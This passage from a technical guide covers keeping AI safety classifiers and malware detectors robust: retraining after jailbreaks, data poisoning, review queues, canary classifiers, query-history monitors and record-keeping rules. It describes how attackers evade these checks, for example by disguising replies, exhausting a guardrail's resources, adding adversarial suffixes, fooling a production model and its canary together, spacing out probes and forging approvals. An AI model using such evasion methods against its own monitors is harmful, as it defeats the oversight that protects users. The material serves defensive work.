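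By this logic the Amazon bypass would have rated very low, perhaps 0. Anthropic still accepted more false alarms to block it. The scale measures what a jailbreak gives an attacker, but in June the company also risked losing access to its product for as long as the controls lasted. An operator in a similar position should record such a reason separately, or a later reader might take the retraining as evidence that the classifier had failed badly.

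### What Anthropic has not published

The table separates what these documents describe from what they leave out.

| Step | Described | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a jailbreak | Monitoring, bug bounty, outside contractors | How long jailbreaks go unnoticed |
| Confirming it | Comparison with weaker models in the Fable 5 case | Who confirms a finding, and by what standard test |
| Grading it | Draft scale for cyberattacks | A response deadline for each level |
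| Updating the classifier | Training on generated variants | Whether people check the variants |
| Testing the update | One to two hours of evaluation, with some results | The acceptance bar |
| Releasing it | Possible delays of days | Who approves the release |

Anthropic said in 2025 that setting a precise numerical target for robustness was difficult. It adopted a largely qualitative standard that requires its safeguards to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. The published safeguards report is a redacted version of an internal one, so Anthropic may have a numerical threshold for acceptance that it has not published.

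The results Anthropic did publish are useful for comparing versions. It tested a release candidate on attacks that had succeeded against an early version of its classifiers. The candidate blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for a previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack. It also blocked 99.7% of the 10,000 prompts in another test, but these were all disguised versions of 25 biology questions, so they amount to far fewer independent trials. The report doesn't give the minimum score required for release, so an outsider can't tell whether 98.3% was well above it or only just.

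### Faults outside the classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe later versions of Anthropic's classifiers and lessons from running them. During development and testing, they found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier gives no protection if a configuration error keeps a request from reaching it or if the service doesn't act on its output. They therefore call for testing the complete system in every environment where it runs.

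The 2025 safeguards report covers the case where the classifiers stop working. A service can then either return an error or answer without them. Anthropic regards a period in which the service answers harmful questions unscreened as somewhat worse than one in which a universal jailbreak is available.

Testing the frozen copy described earlier can't reveal a fault like this, because the copy runs apart from the live service. Before ordering retraining, the operator should also send the captured attacks through the complete service, using the same app or programming interface as the attacker. For each attack, the operator should compare the input sent with the input the classifier received, and the classifier's verdict with what the service then did.

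Suppose a guardrail's operator has 300 captured jailbreaks. The operator sends them through the live service, and 36 (12%) get a harmful reply. The classifier labels only two (0.7%) as harmless when it receives the same jailbreaks directly. The logs show that in the other 34 cases the classifier took too long to respond, and the service answered without waiting. The service exceeds a 5% limit on missed attacks that the classifier meets, so retraining the classifier would not fix the fault. The engineers should make the service return an error when the classifier is late, then repeat the test.

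An attack can also succeed because of how the system is designed. In Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers, one classifier read the user's request and another read the reply without the request. Attackers exploited this by disguising replies so that they made sense only to someone who had seen the request. Cunningham and colleagues responded by having a classifier read each reply together with the request. Their usual training method for request classifiers worked well for this classifier too.

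### Refusals, robustness and human testing

Anthropic trains these classifiers on artificial examples that language models generate from written rules about what to allow and what to block. By Anthropic's account, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems:

- The previous generation read requests and replies separately.
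- The exchange classifier reads them together.
- The two-stage system screens everything with a cheap classifier and sends about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one.
- The production system replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's own internal activity.

To measure robustness, Anthropic paid people to attack each system, with rewards of up to $35,000. The attackers tried to find one strategy that would work on eight dangerous questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

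| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Production requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

These columns show the main benefits and drawbacks of an update. Replacing the two-stage system with the production system cut computation to about an eighth, but raised refusals from 36 to 50 per 100,000 requests. Some refusals are correct, so the production system wrongly refuses at most 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 by running the system on live traffic without letting it block anything. An operator can measure an update's refusal rate the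 same way before it affects users.

The table is much stronger evidence for the saving in compute than for any gain in robustness over the two-stage system. Testing found only one vulnerability in the production system, so the 95% interval for its vulnerability rate extends to 0.028 per thousand queries, well above the previous generation's observed rate. Anthropic also changed the rewards and four of the eight questions between campaigns, and the systems protected different Claude models.

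Human testing is expensive, whereas a team can use a fixed set of artificial attacks to check every new version of a classifier within hours. But a team that repeatedly picks the version that scores best on one set will eventually favour versions that happen to suit that set. Cunningham and colleagues warn against relying on such tests alone and recommend regular attacks by people.

Anthropic's own experiments show how easily a fixed test can influence a design. When the researchers combined the probe with another classifier, they chose the weights that minimised the attack success rate on the same set of about 7,000 exchanges they used to report the result. This probably did little harm, because equal weights performed almost as well. They also sensibly used only exchanges from attackers whose work had never entered the training data, so the classifiers could not have learned those attackers'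 habits.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a strategy that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. When a bounty programme finds nothing, the result may therefore reflect the participants' effort and skill as well as the classifier's robustness.

### Attackers can supply the training data

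Retraining a classifier on captured attacks lets attackers influence what it learns. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who controls a small share of the captured examples can make the updated classifier block harmless requests or miss harmful ones.

The obvious defence is to have a person confirm the examples before training starts, as Sangfor does. The reviewer should check where each captured example came from and limit how many any one account can contribute. They should also inspect the generated variants, because one bad example can produce many bad training records.

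After training, the team should compare refusals subject by subject. Suppose one harmless subject makes up 0.01% of traffic, and the updated classifier blocks all of it. The overall refusal rate would rise only from 0.05% to 0.06%, an increase the team could easily mistake for chance.

The old classifier stays in service while a reviewer checks the generated variants. Checking 1,000 variants at one minute each would take about 17 hours. A random sample of 100 takes under two hours, but if ten of the 1,000 are bad, the sample has only a 65% chance of including at least one. A sample of 300 takes five hours and raises that chance to 97%, though the reviewer must still recognise a bad variant.

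In the running example, each day of waiting costs $24,000, so a five-hour review would cost $5,000, and one that sat in a queue for three days would cost $72,000. If deploying a classifier takes days anyway, as it sometimes does at Anthropic, a reviewer may be able to check the examples during that delay and cancel the release if they look suspicious.

Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Text patterns like those in Peng and colleagues' experiment could be one such mitigation. They are weak against new variants, but a person can read them before they take effect and remove them once the retrained classifier is ready.

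## Inputs that stay suspicious after the model has passed

A classifier can receive a flagged upload after it has passed its robustness test. Someone still has to decide whether to use the model's output for that upload, hold the upload or reject it. The test result doesn't settle this, because it is an average over the test inputs.

Suppose a version of the production model passes with an attack success rate of 4%. It still labels four in every 100 attack files "harmless", and the flagged upload may be one of them. With malware, the average can be badly misleading because every file in the attack is malicious. If the upload belongs to the attack, a label of "harmless" is wrong, however well the model did in its test. The operator needs to know how likely the upload is to belong to the attack, given both the flag and the label.

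The upload may also be a variant that the test left out. For example, outside role-play attacks got past Sangfor's original guardrail far more often than those in the company's own test.

### Errors among the flagged uploads

In the running example, the detector flags 90 of the 100 daily attack uploads and 1% of the 99,900 ordinary ones, for a total of 1,089. We assume that every ordinary upload is harmless and that the model wrongly blocks 1% of them. The table shows the expected errors among the flagged uploads at the two attack success rates from the earlier tests.

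| | 4% attack success | 48% attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 90 attack uploads | 3.6 | 43.2 |
| Errors on 999 ordinary uploads | 10 | 10 |
| All errors | about 14 | about 53 |
| Errors as a share of all flagged uploads | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Malicious share of flagged uploads labelled harmless | 0.4% | 4.2% |

Most of the flagged outputs are correct in both cases, because 92% of the flagged uploads are ordinary.

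The 1% false-positive rate is doubtful if the team measured it on curated examples. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. One detector then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it monitored. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector in the running example would wrongly flag 4,995 ordinary uploads a day, and fewer than one flag in 50 would be genuine. Tehabsim and colleagues advise setting thresholds on traffic that resembles live use and reporting detection separately for each type of attack.

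### When to use, hold or reject an output

*When Not to Classify* (2017) points out that a classifier with the option of declining to answer can minimise expected cost if its designer knows what errors and refusals cost. Let $p$ be the chance that a file labelled harmless is malicious. If a successful attack costs $c_a$, refusing a harmless file costs $c_o$ and a review costs $h$, the expected costs are

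$$\text{use: } c_a p, \qquad \text{hold: } h, \qquad \text{reject: } c_o(1-p).$$

This assumes that the reviewer always finds the right answer. Suppose a successful attack costs $500, as before, a review costs $5, and refusing a harmless file costs $20. The operator should then use the output if $p$ is below 1%, hold it for review if $p$ is between 1% and 75%, and reject it above that. If refusing a harmless file costs only $2, a $5 review is never worthwhile.

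The next table applies one policy to all 1,089 flagged uploads and gives the daily cost.

| Attack success rate | Cost of refusing a harmless file | Use all | Hold all | Reject all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $2 | **$1,820** | $5,445 | $1,998 |
| 48% | $2 | $21,620 | $5,445 | **$1,998** |
| 4% | $20 | **$2,000** | $5,445 | $19,980 |
| 48% | $20 | $21,800 | **$5,445** | $19,980 |

The robustness test therefore does affect an input's status, since it changes the cost of using the outputs. But in the top row, using and rejecting cost almost the same. Rejecting becomes cheaper once the attack success rate passes 4.4%, and the replay test could only place that rate between about 2% and 7%. If a refusal costs $20, the operator should start holding uploads at a success rate of about 12%.

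### Why flags and errors may coincide

These calculations assume that the detector's flags and the classifier's errors are independent within each group of uploads. That may well be wrong for ordinary uploads, because an unusual file can cause both to make mistakes. If the classifier errs on 10% of the flagged ordinary uploads instead of 1%, it makes about 100 errors on them instead of ten. The overall error rate among flagged uploads then rises to 9.5% at an attack success rate of 4% and to 13.1% at 48%.

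Dependence changes the flagged total less for attack uploads. The detector misses ten of them a day, so at a 48% success rate, between 38 and 48 of the wrong outputs are flagged. The other zero to ten reach users unflagged, and an attacker who also targets the detector will push that number towards ten or beyond.

In *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019) at the security company Symantec argued that many detectors of adversarial inputs really detect inputs that are difficult for the classifier, which is a reason to expect dependence. In a typical experiment, every adversarial example fools the classifier and almost no ordinary input does, so a detector of difficult inputs looks like a detector of attacks. In normal traffic, it also flags difficult but innocent inputs.

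In a simple mathematical model, reversing the classifier's decision at every flag lowered accuracy in normal traffic from 0.93 to 0.79. The model's formulas imply that the detector flags about 26% of ordinary inputs and that the classifier is right on about three-quarters of those. A flag therefore justified less confidence in the classifier's label, but not assuming the opposite one.

Echauz and colleagues concluded that operators should respond to campaigns, in which many attack inputs arrive, rather than to single suspicious inputs. During a campaign, their system left the neural network unchanged and added a layer that used recently labelled files to recalculate the probability of malware from the network's score. The layer reversed decisions only in score ranges where the campaign had made the usual decision wrong more often than right. The operator would restore the original model when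 the campaign ended.

Echauz and colleagues tried this on a deliberately weak malware classifier, adding 1,036 altered files to 4,000 ordinary ones. The attack reduced the classifier's performance to roughly chance, and the extra layer recovered part of the loss. In the running example, attacks are 0.1% of traffic, so reversing every "harmless" label on a flagged upload would correct 43 errors a day and create 989 new ones. The method also needs true labels, which they expected to arrive from under a second to days later.

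### The case against holding everything

Holding every flagged upload delays 999 harmless ones a day, and few companies could review so many. *Transcending Transcend* (2020), a study of malware classifiers that reject uncertain inputs, cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. At that rate, one day's flags would take almost two weeks to label. Even a detector with no false alarms would flag 90 uploads a day, which is more than the average company could label.

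The delays also affect some users more than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of an easier set of chemistry questions and 26.05% of an expert set. A classifier with a low average false-alarm rate can therefore still often delay the specialists who depend on the service most.

Attackers can exploit holds. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make a safeguard wrongly block a legitimate user's requests. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes an attack that plants text in a document to make a guardrail produce long chains of reasoning. The guardrail used 13 to 63 times as many tokens (the units of text that language models process), and response times rose by a factor of up to 148. Some systems let requests through when the guardrail runs out of resources, so the attack can also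 be used to bypass the guardrail on those systems.

An attacker in the running example could send 1,000 harmless but suspicious-looking files a day. The queue would grow to about 2,089, and the share of real attacks in it would fall from 8.3% to 4.3%. The operator can limit this by capping the number of held uploads per account and by first reviewing the uploads where a mistake would do the most harm, instead of reviewing them in order of arrival.

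Some services offer limited service instead of just holding a suspicious input. OpenAI tells users that certain requests about cybersecurity or biology need additional safety checks, and lets them retry with a faster but less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting suspicious requests to an older model, and acknowledges that this also affects legitimate security work. A file service could show a held document in an isolated viewer. This would make a hold less disruptive, and so worthwhile at a lower level of suspicion.

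### Classifiers that may decline to answer

A classifier can also abstain without a separate attack detector. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) writes such a system as

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } M(x) \ge t, \\ \text{don't know} & \text{if } M(x) < t, \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $M$ measures how certain its answer is and $t$ is a threshold. The paper argues that $M$ should predict whether the classifier will be wrong, and not whether somebody altered the input. Adversarially trained classifiers label more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a system that rejects every altered image throws away many good answers.

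Malware researchers have used abstention mainly to cope with gradual change in malware. *TESSERACT* (2018) describes quarantining the most uncertain predictions for people to inspect later. This raises accuracy on the remaining files, but the operator can't know in advance how many future files will fall below the threshold and be quarantined. *DRMD* (2025), a detector also included in the MalSets comparison, decides whether to abstain as each file arrives instead of at the end of the month. Its developers trained it with three different penalties for abstaining and used the rejected files for retraining.

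Abstention works badly if $M$ is just the classifier's own confidence, because the attacker can raise that confidence too. In the Symantec malware experiment, the attackers kept only altered files for which the classifier gave the wrong label a probability above 0.97, so a rule that held uncertain files would have released all of them.

### Adding a second check

A second check can shorten the review queue. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives a formula for the share of alarms that are genuine after two checks:

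$$\text{genuine share} = \frac{\Omega\Lambda_1\Lambda_2}{1+\Omega\Lambda_1\Lambda_2}.$$

Here $\Omega$ is the number of attacks per ordinary input, and each $\Lambda$ is a check's detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. For the detector in the running example, $\Lambda_1$ is 90. A second check that catches 90% of attacks with a 5% false-positive rate has a $\Lambda_2$ of 18. Adding it shrinks the queue from 1,089 uploads to about 131 and raises the share that are attacks from 8% to 62%. But it also removes nine of the 90 flagged attacks from the queue, and at 48% attack success the model labels about four of those nine harmless.

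The formula holds only if the two checks err independently. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same language model tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second check always repeats the first one's mistakes, $\Lambda_2$ falls to 1 and the operator gains nothing from running it.

Designers also have to decide whether the second check may release inputs or only confirm suspicions. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a system in which it could only confirm suspicions. On 5,000 requests, the second check cut the share awaiting human review from 68.5% to 38.6%, but raised the share of harmless requests refused without a human decision from 1.51% to 4.73%. Letting it release requests as well would have removed 57 false alarms and let 33 more attacks through. If an attack costs $500 and a false alarm $20, that change would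 have saved $1,140 and cost $16,500.

*HydroJEV* (2026) screens water networks for cyberattacks and faults. Its language-model version releases a case without further review only if a fast model and a second judge both classify it as harmless. All other cases go to a slower reviewer, including any where the fast model fails to respond.

A later check cannot catch an attack that the first stage does not send to it. In *Escalate or Close* (2026), a fast model called Jev caught 99% of one type of web attack that its training had not covered. When a simple text model chose the 20% of traffic that Jev would examine, the combined system caught only 19%. In the running example, the second check likewise misses the ten attack uploads a day that go unflagged, so the team should also run it on a sample of unflagged traffic.

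### Canary classifiers

A canary is a second classifier whose score the operator compares with the production model's. The idea is that an attack built to fool one model will often leave the other unaffected, so a sudden disagreement is suspicious.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a classifier of harmful prompts against an attack that appended 20 tokens to each prompt, chosen to lower the classifier's score. Of 100 attacked prompts, 49 scored below the blocking threshold of 0.5. Leong then compared the classifier's score with that of Llama Guard, another safety classifier, and raised an alarm when the gap exceeded the 95th percentile of gaps on clean inputs.

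Llama Guard exposed 37 of the 49 (75.5%, interval about 62% to 85%). When Leong appended 20 random tokens instead, the alarm rate was 12.2%, so the canary wasn't simply reacting to gibberish. The best single canary exposed 46, and two canaries together exposed 48. But each canary is designed to give a different answer from the production model on about 5% of clean inputs, so using two canaries and counting an alarm from either could affect almost 10% of ordinary traffic.

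General-purpose language models did well with a simpler rule, which raises an alarm if the canary scores a prompt at 0.5 or above and the production model scores it below 0.5. With this rule, GPT-4o mini exposed 41 of the 49 attacks (84%), flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts, and cost about three cents per thousand calls. Its detection rate fell to 63% on Spanish prompts.

Suppose a malware canary had the same 84% detection rate and 0.7% false-alarm rate, and checked the flagged uploads that the production model labels harmless. At 48% attack success, those uploads include 43 attacks and 989 ordinary files. The canary would raise an alarm on about 36 of the attacks and seven of the ordinary files, few enough for reviewers who can label 80 files a day. About 0.7% of the files it cleared would be malicious, just under the 1% limit for using an output. The real figures would probably be worse,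 because flagged files are harder than average for the canary too.

#### When the attacker targets the canary

Leong also gave the attacker the weights of both models, which in this test were two training stages of one larger network. Both scores ended below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts. Some prompts had started below 0.5, so a fairer count is 6 of the 13 prompts that both models had originally recognised as harmful. If attackers in the running example learned to fool the canary on half of the files that fool the model, 2.2% of the cleared files would be malicious, and the operator would have to hold cleared files again.

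A different attacker might try to lower the production model's score $f_A$ while keeping it close to the canary's score $f_B$, by minimising

$$f_A + \lambda(f_B-f_A)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding disagreement. If $f_B$ stays fixed, the minimum occurs at a gap of $1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 2$ and a canary score of 1, the production score therefore stalls at 0.75, and the model still blocks the prompt. This kind of attack failed on 14 of 20 prompts for one pair of models but on only 3 of 10 for another. The obstacle also disappears if the attacker can lower the canary's score as well.

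A different kind of canary may be harder to fool at the same time as the production model. None of 50 suffixes that fooled the original production model also reversed Llama Guard's verdict. But those suffixes targeted only the production model, and the study did not test an attack on both models together.

The canary raises an alarm only when the two models disagree. In one trial with 50 harmful prompts, this happened only once, because both models recognised nearly all of them. The lack of an alarm is harmless when the production model blocks the prompt anyway, but the canary also raises no alarm when both models wrongly pass a prompt.

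#### Alerts and missing scores

Leong's rule is that the monitor produces alerts but makes no automatic decisions. The table gives the recommended response when the general pattern of scores is normal. Leong offers the table as a triage guide that nobody has validated as a security boundary.

| Production model's score | Canary's score | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or above | 0.5 or above | The production model blocks as usual |
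| Below 0.5 | 0.99 or above | Escalate as a suspected targeted attack |
| Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.99 | Human review |
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Apply the production model's decision |

The last row is reasonable for ordinary traffic. If a separate detector has already flagged the input, two low scores are evidence that it is harmless, but the operator still has to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough.

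A canary may also return no score. Leong limited three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to 16 tokens each. They used all of the tokens on reasoning and returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. Leong's software recorded the empty replies as maximum danger, which caused false alarms. Software that recorded them as harmless would have let every attack through. For one of the models, attacked prompts needed about two and a half times as many tokens as simple harmless ones, so a tight limit could cause missing scores on attacks first. The operator should treat a missing score as a failed check and keep the input on hold.

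### Tracking a user's sequence of queries

An attacker who can't see inside a model usually has to send it many similar inputs before one succeeds. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that defenders should look for this probing, much as a website locks an account after repeated wrong passwords. They tested Blacklight, a detector that reduces each input to a set of fingerprints and raises an alarm if a new input matches one of the last 50.

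Blacklight caught 59 of 100 PGD attacks on an image classifier with ordinary training, and 76 of 100 attacks by a method that needs only the model's outputs. When the classifier was adversarially trained, it caught 93 of the PGD attacks and 87 of the others. PGD often fools an ordinary classifier at the first attempt, before there is any earlier query to match. An adversarially trained classifier takes more attempts to fool, so the detector has more queries to compare.

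Eykholt and colleagues then had the attacker send unrelated harmless images between attempts.

| Harmless rounds between attempts | PGD attacks caught | Output-only attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 87 |
| 7 | 86 | 84 |
| 15 | 80 | 81 |
| 35 | 75 | 67 |

The counts are out of 100 runs, although the published outcomes for the last cell cover only 90. With still longer gaps, almost every attack succeeded because the earlier attempt had left the detector's memory. The attacker needs extra queries for this and has to guess roughly how large the memory is. In the running example, though, 50 uploads arrive in about 43 seconds, so a single shared memory that holds 50 uploads would give almost no protection.

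Separate memories for each account last longer, but an attacker can open many accounts. Comparing queries across all users closes that gap but risks more false matches. Eykholt and colleagues found no false matches in three ordinary datasets, the largest with 117,577 photographs of landmarks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a harder case, a security camera whose successive pictures are almost identical. It also describes detectors that look for accounts with many queries close to the boundary between two categories, where an attacker searching for an error is likely to work.

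A clean query history is not enough reason to release a flagged input. Skylight's researchers tested their files on their own copy of Cylance's model, and an attacker who does the same may send the finished file as the first upload. A suspicious history is more useful, because it lets the operator hold all the flagged inputs from one account as a group.

Conversations with language models pose a similar problem, since an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that monitors that read the whole history separated such attacks from harmless conversations better than monitors that read one message at a time, on all nine models that ran both. But flags from a monitor that reads the whole history can still be unhelpful. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), one such monitor raised an alarm in 12.11% of conversations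 that ended in a successful jailbreak and in 15.1% of the others, so a flagged conversation was slightly less likely than an unflagged one to have ended in a jailbreak.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports better results from a monitor that links activity across sessions and accounts. Six people used more than 1,100 user identities to attack successive versions of the monitor over two months. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, even when the attackers changed identity. It did not flag them more often as activity built up within one conversation. The attackers also forged classifier results and approvals to mislead the monitor, which detected this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%).

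### Releasing a held input

A held upload should stay on hold until someone has new evidence about it, even if it has waited a long time or the queue is full. For applications that can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI advises developers to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and to refuse them if no review is available. A file service can set a time limit on holds, but an upload that reaches the limit should go back to the sender with a way to appeal.

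An independent review provides the most direct evidence. The reviewer should label the file using the same procedure as in the robustness test, before seeing the production model's output, and then compare the two. If the reviewer confirms that the file belongs to the attack, the operator should reject the model's "harmless" label, even if the model's average success rate is high.

A second source of evidence can replace the reviewer if the attacker could not have changed it along with the file. A valid digital signature from a known publisher qualifies, as does a canary model that has withstood attacks aimed at both it and the classifier. Asking the same classifier again does not qualify, and neither does a statement inside the input that someone has approved it, since attackers have already forged such statements.

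Evidence about the sender can also help in judging a suspicious input. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offers approved security researchers more permissive models, because OpenAI's monitors may otherwise interfere with their work. Approval makes an attack less likely, but it does not show that a particular request is harmless, and someone may have stolen the account.

The operator can also release an upload based on a test that covers its variant. The simplest case is an exact copy of a file from the replay test. The team already knows the correct label and the model's answer, and the same model version with the same settings should give that answer again. For a new variant, the team has to reproduce the alteration on other files and attack the model with them. In the running example, less than 1% of the flagged files that the model labels harmless are malicious as long as the attack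 success rate is below about 11%. If all the attack uploads used the tested variant, 26 independent trials without a success would establish with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

The re-optimised attack succeeded 48% of the time, so the team can't use a test to justify releasing files of that kind until it has repaired the model. After the repair, the team should run every held file through the new version, because the held outputs came from the old one. Any file whose label changes should go to a reviewer, and the operator should log the evidence behind each release.

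## What the record of the decision should contain

Someone who took no part in the decision to retrain or keep a model may have to rely on that decision months later. That person needs to know which model the team tested, which attack they used and how often it succeeded. No existing standard covers all of this, but operators can borrow from software security, medical regulation and European AI law.

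### Whether a known flaw affects a product

Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a machine-readable format in which a software supplier or a third party states whether a known flaw affects a product. *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists the required fields. A working group drafted the document, and it isn't official CISA policy. Each statement covers one flaw and gives one of four statuses.

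| Status | Meaning | What the author must add |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | The flaw does not affect the product, so it needs no repair | A reason |
| Affected | The flaw affects the product | A recommended action |
| Fixed | The product contains a fix | Nothing |
| Under investigation | Nobody has reached a final answer yet | Nothing, but the status should change later |

A product can be marked "not affected" for five standard reasons. It may lack the vulnerable component, or contain the component without the vulnerable code. It may contain the code but never run it, or run it in a way that no attacker can influence. A built-in protection may also block the attack. CISA's earlier guidance, *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), gives the example of programs that used the OpenSSL library only to generate random numbers. OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw did not affect them because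 they never called the faulty function.

Several of these rules would suit a robustness record. If the status differs between versions, the author has to write separate statements, so Cylance's patched cloud service and its unpatched home edition would have needed one each. The author must be a person or an organisation, and any software that helped produce the statement goes in another field. Every edit requires a new version number.

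The status "not affected" describes a product, not the safety of an incoming file. A mail server with no Java code isn't affected by the flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library. But a message written to exploit that flaw is still malicious, and the server may forward it to a machine that runs Log4j.

The format's standard reasons also suit classifiers poorly, because they concern whether an attacker can trigger a piece of faulty code, which usually has a yes-or-no answer. A model that mislabels 4% of attack files fits none of them. A detector that flags 90% of attacks doesn't count as a built-in protection either, because CISA requires such protections to prevent exploitation completely, at least by known methods. An author could put the test counts in the optional notes, but other software can't depend on them being there.

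CISA also says that a status is an assertion that the reader may reject, not a "discussion-ending declaration". Readers can judge a claim about a classifier only if the record includes the evidence for it.

### Extending VEX to AI

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argued that AI systems need their own vulnerability records, partly because their behaviour depends on data and can vary between runs. Two later proposals build on VEX, but neither records how often an attack succeeds.

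*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) describes software that compares the components of an AI system with a public catalogue of known flaws. The software checks whether the vulnerable code runs, whether a protective setting is active and whether isolation limits the damage. It divides the status "affected" into "mitigated" and "requires review". A classifier's operator could use "mitigated" for a weak model protected by a working filter, but the paper applies these statuses to catalogued flaws in software components, not to a model's wrong answers.

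The other proposal, AIVEX, would extend the VEX format of CycloneDX, a standard for listing software components. Its creator, the security researcher Devashri Datta, explained it in SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model Built to Reduce Supply Chain Threat*. It would add fields for a model's origin, the type of attack, the stage of the AI life cycle and any safety function involved. Datta said the CycloneDX working group was considering the proposal.

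Security agencies from seven countries and the European Union have also published guidance on listing the parts of an AI system. According to SecurityWeek, the list should include models, performance indicators and security properties, among other things. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the agencies call such a list "not sufficient" by itself and want it connected to vulnerability tools and security advisories. An operator could connect its robustness records to these tools and advisories too.

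### A public entry without a test result

AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry on the Cylance bypass. The entry describes the attack in one sentence, classifies it as an adversarial example, names two affected products (CylancePROTECT and Cylance Smart Antivirus) and lists three references.

The entry omits Skylight's test counts, the product versions, the vendor's fix and any verdict on robustness. AVID published it on 31 March 2023, more than three and a half years after the vendor announced the fix, and last modified it the same day. A customer who read only this entry couldn't tell whether the current version withstands the attack.

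An operator can still cite the entry's number, AVID-2023-V004, in the record to identify the attack, then add the variants they tested and the results.

### Approving a change in advance

In the United States, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve changes to the model in advance. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the maker submits a plan with its original application to market the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new application for each.

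A predetermined change control plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), also explains when a change still requires a new submission, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

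A malware team could write a similar plan before any attack occurs. The plan might let engineers retrain the same network on the original data plus new attack files. They could release the retrained model if they were 95% confident that the attack's success rate was below 5%, if the success rate of every earlier attack was still within its own limit, and if clean accuracy had fallen by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Removing features from the model, as Cylance did, would fall outside the plan and need separate approval.

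Such a plan saves time during an incident because nobody has to negotiate the acceptance criteria. But it covers only changes, so it doesn't require the operator to record a decision to keep a production model that passes its test.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the technical duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A malware scanner for a file service probably belongs to neither group, but a classifier that screens job applications may well fall under Annex III.

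Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, they must also record who verified the results. These logs can show which model version labelled an input, but Article 12 doesn't require them to include robustness test results.

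*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people work alongside an AI system, because many serious failures come from confusion about who does what. In the running example, such a log could show that an upload left the queue but not whether a reviewer or a script released it.

Article 15 of the Act covers robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs designed to make a model err. It sets no maximum attack success rate, so the provider must choose and justify one. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial changes to inputs from natural shifts in the data. The record should make the same distinction, since training on examples of one may not help a model handle the other.

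Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and review experience from its use after it is on the market, to find out whether the system needs corrective action. The plan for this monitoring is part of the system's technical documentation. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the European Commission must publish guidance, including a template for the plan, by 2 September 2027, but no longer has to adopt a binding template.

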